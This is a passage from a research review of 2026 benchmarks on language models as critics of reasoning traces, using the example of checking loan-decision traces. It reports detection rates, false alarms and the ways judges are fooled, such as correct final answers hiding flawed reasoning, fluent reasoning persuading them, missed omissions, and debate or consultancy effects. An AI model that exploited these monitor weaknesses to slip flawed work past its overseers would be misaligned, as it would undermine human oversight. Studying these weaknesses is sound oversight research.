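*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether an encoder's probabilities reveal its mistakes. The benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of model responses in seven languages. Language models judged which response was better and wrote rationales. An encoder then compared each rationale, as the premise, with three hypotheses: that response A was better, that B was better, or that they were equally good. The hypothesis with the highest entailment probability counted as the rationale's verdict.

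This closely resembles the causal check, since it tests which verdict a reason supports and ignores whether the reason is true. People read 390 of the rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and identified the verdicts themselves. The encoder agreed with them on 83.6 percent when its highest entailment probability was at least 0.5, and on 60.5 percent otherwise. The sample was split evenly between the two groups, so the counts are as follows:

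| Highest entailment probability | Rationales | Disagreements with people |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 | 195 | 32 |
| Below 0.5 | 195 | 77 |

Sending the lower group to people would therefore catch 77 of the 109 disagreements, or 71 percent. But 16 percent of the automatic verdicts would still be wrong, which is too many for a bank to accept without further checks. The workload could also be large, because only 33 to 57 percent of the rationales written by people reached 0.5, depending on the language. In most languages, a reviewer would have to read more than half.

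In 30 of the 109 disagreements, the annotator couldn't tell which verdict the rationale supported. FinNLI also has unclear cases. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.5 on pairs where all the experts agreed and felt confident, but 67.2 on the rest. A review process needs an "unclear" option as well as "right" and "wrong".

The cut-off of 0.5 doesn't carry over directly to the credit data. It applies to the plain probability of entailment, whereas the entailment score leaves out the neutral class and so can suggest a confident verdict that the encoder's full probabilities don't support. In the causal check on the invented loan trace, this rule would send all four points to a person. A bank would have to choose the cut-off using its own labelled cases and repeat this for each writing model, since agreement in PRIMEAPE ranged from 54 percent for rationales by Qwen3-32B to 95 percent for those by Gemini 2.5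 Pro, with only 24 to 39 rationales from each.

Flagging only low-probability verdicts also misses mistakes that an encoder makes with confidence, such as treating an expected event as real. A word search could send pairs to a reviewer if the premise contains "said", "accused", "expects" or "even though", or if both texts contain numbers. Another warning sign is a label that changes when the hypothesis is reworded without changing its meaning. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (Arakelyan, 2024) tests NLI models this way. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the confident verdicts, because the word search and the rewording test won't catch every kind of mistake.

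## How well do strong language models find the errors?

Unlike an encoder, a large language model can read a whole trace at once, follow a written definition of an error, and name the kind of error it finds. GPT-4o had no such definition when it scored close to chance on causal errors in the credit data. Several benchmarks from 2026 give the critic much fuller instructions.

### Traces that reason from documents

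*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is the benchmark closest to checking a loan trace against a profile. Its traces come from ten models that were given source documents and told to use nothing else. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and eight open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. A step passes if every claim it introduces is supported by the documents or follows logically from them. The paper calls this "context faithfulness".

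The questions come from four older datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from entrance and civil service exams. Pham and colleagues removed the exam questions that need information from outside the passage, which made up 65 percent of ReClor and 52 percent of LogiQA. The question "Does this applicant have good credit?" would probably be removed too, because a profile alone doesn't determine the answer.

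To find out what kinds of error occur, Qwen3.5-27B was asked to criticise reasoning steps in its own words. Some 30,000 critiques were sorted into 138 clusters of similar wording, and the clusters were merged by hand into eight categories. Errors on the Wikipedia questions form the grounding track, and errors on the exam questions form the inference track.

| Track | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
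| Grounding | Groundedness violation | No passage gives a film director's place of death, and the step settles on Rome because a passage mentions an embassy there |
| Grounding | Contradiction | The passage has the French winning at Borodino, and the step has the Russians winning |
| Grounding | Confusion | The step gives Finland the Dutch word for a type of college |
| Grounding | Evidence neglect | The step claims that a building's date is missing, although the passage gives it |
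| Inference | Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to have influence, and the step makes the *inability* to unite the requirement |
| Inference | Wrong argument reading | The step makes Napoleon a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Inference | Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada, and the step sends him there |
| Inference | Overreaching claim | "Almost all advances" becomes "every advance" |

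In the loan trace, the "large savings" would be a contradiction and the invented house would be a groundedness violation. Treating missed repayments as evidence that the applicant is "dependable" doesn't clearly fit any category. Despite its name, reversed reasoning doesn't cover this error, because it refers to mixing up the direction of a rule.

Pham and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Gemma-4-31B and got the same eight categories. The inference categories depend more on the researchers' choices, though, because the first clustering put all the deductive errors into one group, and they had to run it again with a prompt about logical structure to split that group. The two models also differed on how common the error types are. Reversed reasoning made up 26 percent of inference errors in Qwen's critiques and 13 percent in Gemma's.

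### A test set made of disagreements

Three open models then judged every step in about 160,000 traces. The traces on which they largely agreed became the training set. For the test set, Pham and colleagues picked 437 traces, containing 2,044 steps, on which the models disagreed. Two people labelled each trace independently, and another person settled conflicts. The annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.82 on whether a step was faulty and 0.75 on the category.

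That is much better than the alpha of just under 0.5 in REVEAL. GRACE's annotators had the complete source instead of search results. They could also reject a trace as unsuitable before labelling it, which may have removed some ambiguous cases.

The scores below are probably lower than the same models would get on ordinary traces, because the cases were chosen to be hard. The selection also puts the three judges at a disadvantage, since whenever they split on a yes-or-no label, at least one of them must be wrong. Two of the three, both from the Qwen3.5 family, reappear in the results, as does a Gemma 4 model. The selection may explain part of the gap between these models and GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

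The table gives F1 scores from mid-2026. "Tuned" models had further training on GRACE's training set.

| Model | Finding faulty steps, grounding | Finding faulty steps, inference | Finding faulty steps, average | Naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.7 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 54.4 |
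| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8 | 61.9 | 66.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 77.3 | 65.1 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, tuned | 74.3 | 62.8 | 68.6 | 64.8 |
| *Flagging every step* | *63* | *46* | *55* | |

The last row is a baseline calculated from the share of faulty steps, which is 44 to 49 percent in the Wikipedia datasets and about 30 percent in the exam datasets. The baseline is correct only if F1 measures how well a model finds faulty steps rather than sound ones, which seems likely from the scores. The untuned Qwen3-8B scores below this baseline. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 score far above it but still make many mistakes.

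Naming an error's category is a weakness of some models, but it is not clearly harder than detecting the error. Pham and colleagues conclude that naming is harder, because every model they compare scores lower on it, but the two scores have different baselines. Flagging everything gives a detection F1 of 55, while guessing evenly among the four categories gives a naming F1 of at most 25. Measured from these baselines, Gemini 3.1 Pro covers 59 percent of the distance to a perfect score in detection and 63 percent in naming. GPT-5.4 covers 52 percent in detection and 45 percent in naming.

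The tuned 4-billion-parameter model classified errors better than GPT-5.4 (64.8 against 58.4) but was ten points worse at finding them. Its training examples showed where one category ends and the next begins, whereas GPT-5.4 had only the definitions. Learning those boundaries evidently helps less in deciding whether a step is wrong at all.

### What the instructions contribute

The critics in these tests received a list of error types with definitions. Without this list, Gemma-4-31B's average detection score fell by 8.7 points, to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell by 5.9, to 68.7. Both models lost more on the inference track (10.1 and 9.2 points) than on the grounding track (7.4 and 2.6), probably because "faulty inference" is harder to understand without a definition than a document's failure to support a claim.

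The shorter prompt asked only for a yes-or-no label on each step, so the models may also have done worse because they wrote less before judging. Still, a nine-point effect is large enough to make the bare one-word question in the credit study a plausible cause of GPT-4o's poor results there.

Judging each step separately, given only the steps before it, had no consistent effect. Gemma-4-31B's score fell by ten points and Qwen3.5-27B's rose by one.

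GRACE also shows that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, since 49.5 percent of the test traces with at least one faulty step still reached the correct answer. However, some steps counted as faulty are true. Asked about a footballer's club, Qwen3.5-27B wrote that the club was based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is correct, but the step counts as faulty because the passages don't mention it. In another trace, the model misread an argument in the first step and corrected itself in the second, but the first step still counts as faulty. Neither step would worry a reader who only wants the right answer, but an unsupported claim like the one about Bromma would matter to a bank that must justify a decision from the documents on file.

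### Are logical errors harder to find than factual ones?

REVEAL suggested in 2024 that a checker can be good at checking facts but poor at checking logic. Two benchmarks of financial writing seem to show the same pattern in large language models. In both, the model proofreads reports, contracts and similar documents with planted errors, rather than reasoning traces.

In Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinReasoning*, each long Chinese text contains one to three planted errors. The critic has to find the error, explain it and correct it, and the score combines all three. Averaged over 19 models, it was 52.7 for factual errors and 40.7 for logical ones. The difference was greater for finding the faulty sentence alone, where the average F1 was 40.0 for facts and 21.5 for logic. Strong models show the same gap in the combined score:

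| Model | Factual errors | Logical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 74.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.1 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 51.8 |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinED-Bench, a set of 973 financial documents, again mostly Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. A critic gets credit only if it quotes the faulty sentence and names the right type of error. In a test from May 2025, GPT-4o had an F1 of 52.3 on errors that take only general knowledge to spot, such as a date of 31 April. It scored 47.4 on errors of financial knowledge and 38.0 on errors of reasoning, such as a text that reports growth of 10.9 percent when the table below it gives 5.7 percent.

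People found the reasoning errors harder as well. Their F1 fell from 70.2 on general knowledge to 57.9 on reasoning. On the reasoning errors they were also much more selective than GPT-4o:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 57% |
| People | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than the people did, but it also raised about five false alarms for every two correct flags. Even this result may overstate how well it detects errors. GPT-4o wrote the planted errors and screened them for suitability before the experts did, so the benchmark probably contains few errors that GPT-4o can't recognise.

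"Logic" also means something different in these documents than in a loan trace. Comparing a growth rate in a paragraph with one in a distant table mostly requires finding both numbers. GRACE comes closer to testing inference, and there the pattern mostly disappears for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on the inference track than on the grounding track. GPT-5.4 scored six points lower on the inference track, but the baseline of flagging everything is also 17 points lower there.

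The models' clearest weakness with causal language is labeling the type of error. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) planted six types of error in summaries of news and encyclopedia articles. One type was the reversed link, where the summary swaps a cause with its effect or puts two events in the wrong order. General models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, labeled only 0 to 27 percent of the reversed links correctly. Two small models that Bai and colleagues had tuned labeled 87 and 89 percent correctly.

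This result is less serious than it looks, because the percentages imply only about 30 such cases, and a model that noticed the reversal but called it a wrong relation would count as having failed. The tuned models had also trained on errors generated by the same process as those in the test. On FRANK, an older dataset of errors in summaries, the tuned Qwen model scored 77.2 and GPT-5 scored 76.5 under coarser yes-or-no scoring.

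### Planted errors and false alarms

In C2-Faith, Mittal and Arike show a critic the same step with and without an error, which lets them measure how often it objects to sound reasoning. They started with PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which people had labelled every step, and kept 450 solutions whose steps were all marked correct and useful. The median solution has 13 steps.

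A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution to break the logic, and the rest stayed unchanged. For example, "add 19x" might become "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" might become "4! = 24", which is true but not what the solution needs. The judges did two tasks. In the first, they saw the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the second, they saw the whole solution and had to name the bad step or report that there was none. The judges also did both tasks with the original solutions.

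| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One step:** altered steps rejected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| **One step:** original steps rejected | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| **Whole solution:** altered solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| **Whole solution:** original solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| **Whole solution:** exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |

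In the second row of the table, o4-mini has the highest balanced accuracy on single steps at 0.91, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 0.83, although DeepSeek-V3.1 looks like the best detector in the first row.

Even a false positive rate of 10 percent is high when a solution has many steps. If o4-mini checked a 13-step solution with one bad step in this way, it would wrongly flag an average of 1.2 of the 12 sound steps, so most of the steps it flagged would be sound.

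When shown the whole solution, the judges objected to 40 to 55 percent of solutions that people had found flawless. These false objections also help explain why the judges so often named the wrong step, since a judge that doubts sound steps will often object to one before it reaches the real error. On average they pointed 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, and Mittal and Arike suspect that a judge stops at the first step it finds suspicious. When the judges flagged an altered solution, 76 to 81 percent of their answers were within two steps of the error, which would still save a human reviewer some reading.

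These false alarm rates may not be a fixed property of the models. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the older o1-mini accepted 91.7 percent of correct solutions in 2024. Mittal and Arike used a single prompt for each task, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might remove some of the failures. A stronger model also doesn't necessarily raise fewer alarms. In Bai and colleagues' test, GPT-5 flagged 59 percent of the summaries with no planted error, and GPT-4o flagged 15 percent.

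When a rewrite changed only a number or an operator, o4-mini caught it 93 to 95 percent of the time, but it caught 81 percent of the 37 rewrites that reworded a step more heavily while staying on topic. The altered steps it caught also contained far more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. A loan trace is nearly all words, so detection rates may be lower there.

All three judges caught the same 80 percent of altered steps, and Mittal and Arike suggest that combining them could raise detection above 98 percent. But if one objection were enough to reject a step, the three together would also reject between 30 and 51 percent of sound steps, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

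### Missing steps

C2-Faith also tests whether a judge notices missing reasoning. Mittal and Arike randomly deleted 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the middle steps and had the judges rate the completeness of the remaining reasoning from 0 to 4. For reference ratings, they used GPT-4.1 again and showed it the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
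| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

The judges' ratings were too high throughout, and their rank correlation with the reference was at most 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the reference comes from a model rather than people, and a random deletion may remove a step that any competent reader could fill in. But a judge that gives nearly 3 out of 4 to a solution missing most of its middle is of little use for spotting omissions. None of the checks on the credit data tests for omissions either, so a trace that cited the applicant's steady job in her favor but left out her missed repayments would pass them all.

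### Newer models on mathematics

The judges in C2-Faith all date from 2025. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (November 2026) has the most recent result for finding a wrong step. It uses Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge and validates it on 200 solutions from the two easier parts of ProcessBench. Opus 5.5 identified the exact wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 correct ones.

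By ProcessBench's formula, that result scores 90.6, only slightly above the 87.9 that o1-mini reached on the full benchmark in 2024. The judge also had a reference solution and the final answer, which makes the task easier. Some of the remaining misses may be disagreements about which step is the first wrong one, since Opus 5.5 was within one step of the labelled error in 94 of the 100 flawed solutions. The false alarm rate of 3 percent is more impressive, although the answer key also makes it easier to recognize a correct solution.

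Harder mathematics separates the models better. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested critics on Hard2Verify, which has 200 solutions to open-ended competition problems, with an average of about nine steps each, of which about four are wrong. The critic has to find all of them. The score, called balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of correct steps that the critic leaves alone. Flagging steps at random can't get above 50. These are the results from August 2026:

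| Critic | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 on GRACE but scored 14 points lower than it on this benchmark, so a critic's rank on one kind of reasoning is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Newer versions of a model don't always do better either. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 and its predecessor, GPT-5, scored 85.8.

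About 82 percent of Opus 4.6's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the bad steps, which is the opposite fault to that of the judges in C2-Faith. It may have missed some of them because critics were instructed to report only specific, well-grounded problems.

Asking a model several times recovers many of the errors that a single pass misses. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, judge each solution independently and then debate their findings. Together the copies scored 82.3, 13 points more than the best single copy. Checking the 200 solutions this way cost $12, compared with $79 for one pass by Opus 4.6. Most of the gain came from pooling the findings rather than from the debate. A majority vote did much worse because two copies seldom flagged exactly the same step.

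Errors in long traces are still hard to find. On DeltaBench, whose traces run to thousands of tokens, Opus 4.6 had a balanced F1 of 58.4 and the gpt-oss panel had 61.5. Random flagging can reach 50, so Opus 4.6 was not far above chance. Under the benchmark's original scoring, Opus 4.6 got 43.4, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo, the leader in 2025.

### When someone has written down what to check

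Current models do much better when they have a precise list of criteria to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (October 2026) tests whether a model can tell which of 2,586 listed criteria an AI agent met while carrying out its tasks. The paper's checking system had an F1 of 0.96 with GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.95 with Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.93 with Claude Opus 5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it missed 21 of roughly 700 unmet criteria and wrongly marked 44 met criteria as unmet. This task differs from finding an unknown error in an argument because the list specifies where to look.

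TASTE tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, a task with no list of errors or single faulty step to find. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of AI agents.

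## Why is critique hard even for strong models?

Current models solve nearly all school mathematics problems, but they still approve bad solutions to them. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some supported by interventions and others by correlations. In an intervention, researchers change one thing, such as the final answer, and check whether the critic's verdict changes too. A correlation shows only that two things vary together, so something else may cause both.

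| Proposed explanation | What researchers changed | What they only observed |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer hides bad reasoning | The final answer, in the text and in the model's activations | How critics justify their verdicts |
| Fluent reasoning persuades | Whether the judge sees the reasoning, and whether stray sentences interrupt it | Stronger judges usually resist better |
| A missing step leaves nothing to point at | The type of planted error and the critic's instructions | Good judges can be poor at this error |
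| The author's explanation frames the check | Whether an independent critic takes part | Which pairs of models benefit |
| The critic can't solve the problem | No direct change to solving ability | Better solvers are mostly better checkers |

### A right answer hides bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that combine a right answer with bad reasoning. Each has one of four flaws. In the loan problem, where the woman should repay 5,280 euros in 24 instalments of 220 euros, the flaws would look like this:

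- **Missing premise**: the problem no longer mentions two years, but the solution still uses 24 payments.
- **Shuffled reasoning**: the solution divides the total by 24 before working out the total.
- **Missing reasoning**: a necessary step, such as adding the charge to the loan, is gone.
- **Circular reasoning**: the solution asserts that the instalment must be 220 euros because no other amount satisfies the terms.

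Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. Their instructions included examples in which shuffled steps and invented premises lost marks. The same models solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems. They also gave full marks to at least 90.5 percent of the sound solutions and marked down at least 97.4 percent of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse when a right answer followed bad reasoning:

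| Grader | Flawed solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| People (school problems only) | 74.5% |

One student's solution to a problem about a collection of toy cars was circular. It cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and never derived its answer. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with a valid equation that the student had not written.

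The 195 human participants were only 6 points worse at grading these solutions than at solving problems, but their grading was still less accurate than Claude Fable 5's. They solved just 81 percent of the problems and marked down 17 percent of the sound solutions, so their balanced accuracy was about 0.79. Claude Fable 5 reached at least 0.87, on a set that included harder problems.

To test whether the answer affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and raised each correct numerical answer by one. The models then changed 50 to 87 percent of their verdicts to "incorrect". In a second test, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the model's internal activations at the answer with those produced by the wrong answer. This reversed 52 to 86 percent of the verdicts, and replacing the activations in a single layer reversed 14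 to 47 percent.

The final answer clearly influences the verdict, but a teacher would also reject a solution with a wrong final answer. In one example, the model rejected the altered solution because a coefficient in the answer was wrong, but didn't object to the empty reasoning. In another, it still accepted the altered solution. To show that a right answer makes critics miss bad reasoning, researchers would have to remove the answer and see whether critics then find the flaw.

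Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell sound reasoning from flawed. They trained it on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89 percent of new solutions of these two kinds, but less than 50 percent of flawed solutions that the model had accepted. They conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's representation of the reasoning.

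This doesn't follow, because every solution in the experiment had a right answer. The probe may have done well by learning to predict the model's verdict, which always matched the truth in its training data. Such a probe would fail on solutions that the model wrongly accepted.

The C2-Faith results of Mittal and Arike count partly against the explanation that a correct final answer misleads judges. Their altered solutions also kept their correct answers, yet the judges flagged most of them. A step that states something false probably stands out more than a missing or misplaced one. But the judges also flagged many sound solutions, and they separated good steps from bad ones much better when the text stopped at the step in question, before the final answer. This fits the explanation, although the judges also had the advantage of being shown which step to examine.

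One remedy is to hide the outcome. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which one checker sees only the result, while another reads the work without learning the result or who produced the work. This is difficult in mathematics, because the last step usually states the answer and a strong critic can work it out anyway. For a loan decision, the causal check can't hide the outcome because it needs the verdict. The evaluation prompt in *PRIME* (2026) instead requires separate judgments of the process and the outcome, so a right answer can't count toward the judgment of the derivation.

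Training critics to score individual steps hasn't solved the problem. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and one other specialised judge. They marked down 70 to 94 percent of the solutions with wrong answers, but only 42 to 68 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers. A likely cause is that automatic training labels measure only whether a step helps reach the right answer. A strong model that continues from a faulty step can fill the gap or reorder the steps and still get the answer right, so the faulty step gets a good score.

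### Fluent reasoning persuades

Reasoning can also make a wrong answer look right. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The table shows results on 500 factual questions. "Agreement" is the share of verdicts that matched the truth.

| Judge | Writer of the reasoning | Answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Agreement, without and with reasoning |
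|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 58% → 88% | 58% → 33% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B | 44% → 41% | 74% → 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 43% → 19% | 76% → 84% |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% → 92% | 88% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49% → 70% | 90% → 56% |

Only 23 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, and its reasoning misled the weak judge but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked to name the girl in a music video, for example, Qwen3-8B gave the wrong name in its reasoning, repeated it with invented details and concluded that it must be right. These details can help a judge that knows the subject catch the mistake, but one that doesn't may take them as evidence for the answer.

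DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled even the strong judges. GPT-4o accepted 17 percent of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87 percent with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate rose from 12 to 63 percent. Both judges rejected most of the wrong answers when they saw no reasoning, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

Showing a judge the reasoning doesn't always reduce its agreement. On school mathematics, where Qwen3-8B got 94 percent of the answers right, its agreement as a judge rose from 75 to 95 percent when it saw the reasoning. The rise came from accepting 99 percent of the answers, which on a harder set would mean accepting most of the wrong ones.

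Tu and colleagues tested whether fluency itself matters by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They left the answer and the rest of the text unchanged. Putting the sentences at the beginning lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 49 to 18 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24 to 1 percent. About 45 percent of the answers were right, so GPT-4o must have rejected more than half of the right ones. Putting the sentences at the end usually had a smaller effect. Making them false didn't consistently lower acceptance further.

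This is good evidence that judges respond to features other than whether the answer is right. It is weaker evidence that they respond to fluency in particular, because stray sentences about astronomy are also a reasonable sign that the writer has malfunctioned. The judges had to reply with one word, without reasoning first, so the effect may be smaller in a critic that works through the problem. They also judged the answer, not the reasoning.

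People are influenced by style too. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 participants explanations of moral judgments, each in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. Participants reported an error in 50 percent of the hedged explanations and 41 percent of the confident ones.

Withholding the reasoning would have kept GPT-4o at 88 percent agreement, but that only works when the aim is to judge answers, so a critic of reasoning needs another remedy. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried one in *Faithful or Fabricated?* on judges that compared two summaries. The judge first writes notes on each summary and quotes the source. It can't change these notes later, and must base its scores and then its preference on them alone. To test the method, Tapwal and colleagues attached false labels saying which summary came from a language model. Judges using the method changed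 their verdicts and explanations much less in response to the labels than ordinary judges did.

A loan critic could do the same by copying out the lines of the profile relevant to each reasoning point before deciding whether the point is sound. But the evidence for this approach comes from summaries, and a judge can still choose poor quotations.

### A missing step leaves nothing to point at

A critic can detect a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to detect an omission it has to work out what a complete argument would contain and then notice that part of it is missing.

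Park and colleagues planted three types of error in explanations of moral judgments about a picture and a short text. They removed a critical premise or step, added a contradiction, or made up a detail. Six models and the human participants then looked for errors.

| Planted error | Found by people | Found by models |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |

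The people also reported errors in 16 percent of the explanations that had none. Asking a model repeatedly doesn't help much with omissions. When the researchers asked one model about each explanation five times, it caught every contradiction all five times, but it caught only 42 percent of the omissions even once.

Much of the difficulty lies in the instructions, though. Park and colleagues compared three prompts:

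| Prompt | Omissions found | Sound explanations flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general question about errors | 31% | 20% | 0.56 |
| A list of error types | 79% | 20% | 0.80 |
| A question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 0.70 |

The list of error types more than doubled detection without raising more false alarms. If models were unable to detect gaps, naming the error type wouldn't have helped this much. GRACE's list of error types also improved detection. The prompt aimed at omissions caught 11 more of every 100 incomplete explanations than the list did, but it also wrongly flagged 30 more of every 100 sound ones. That prompt probably made the model more likely to report a gap without making it better at recognising one.

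Even careful explanations leave premises unstated, so a critic that flagged every unstated premise would flag every loan trace. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, so models aren't alone in having trouble with them.

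Noticing omissions also seems to be a separate skill from noticing false statements. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, had seven models choose between a correct answer and one with a planted flaw. On the 245 hardest pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7 percent. But when the flaw was an omitted qualification, its accuracy was only 59.2 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored about 11 points higher on these omissions.

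The seven judges' ranking on omissions was nearly the reverse of their ranking on factual errors, with a correlation of −0.86. Seven is a small sample, and Li and colleagues chose the hardest pairs by finding ones that at least one of these judges got wrong. On a separate hard set of 139 pairs, which they built without using the judges' errors, the two judges most sensitive to omissions were among the bottom three overall. A bank that picks its critic by overall accuracy could therefore choose one that misses what the trace leaves out.

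### The author's explanation frames the check

A critic that reads an explanation before forming its own view may check only whether the explanation is internally consistent. For example, if the explanation is that an applicant's job makes her a good risk, the critic may check the claims about her job but overlook her savings.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was right. In the one-sided version, called consultancy, the strong model also argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and decided whether it agreed with the solution before hearing any arguments.

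Arguing for a solution, right or wrong, made the judge more likely to accept it. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model pairs. The last two columns, based on a review of transcripts, show how often the judge worked something out for itself when its verdict was right.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
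|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that improved, the judge marked wrong solutions as correct 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

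In the two pairs where Elasky and colleagues had the judge hear from a second advocate, the judge still did worse than with debate, so debate's benefit didn't come merely from more text or computation. But the critic was also a stronger model than the judge. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own score, so the judge may have gained mainly by adopting the critic's opinion.

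The evidence that judges inherit the author's framing is thin. It comes from reading transcripts. Elasky and colleagues found that most errors on the puzzles came from inheriting the framing, while most errors on code came from taking shortcuts. A direct test would give the same critic each solution with and without the author's explanation and compare the errors it finds.

In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critique. It summarised the critic's objection as evidence instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose measuring the critic's advantage over the judge and the change in the judge's checking before using a critic, but their rule comes from five pairs of models, and they present it as a hypothesis.

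When the remedy worked, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument changed few verdicts. One independent critique, which the judge must then verify, would be enough.

### The critic can't solve the problem

Models that are good at solving problems tend to be good at checking solutions, as you'd expect if a model has to understand a proof to check it. But there are many exceptions.

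*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models check solutions more accurately on the tasks they solve more accurately. Some tasks are also inherently easier to check. A finished Sudoku is much faster to check than to solve, whereas checking the product of two matrices offers no such shortcut. Checking a loan trace against the profile is more like checking a Sudoku, since the critic can look up each fact without deciding whether the applicant will repay.

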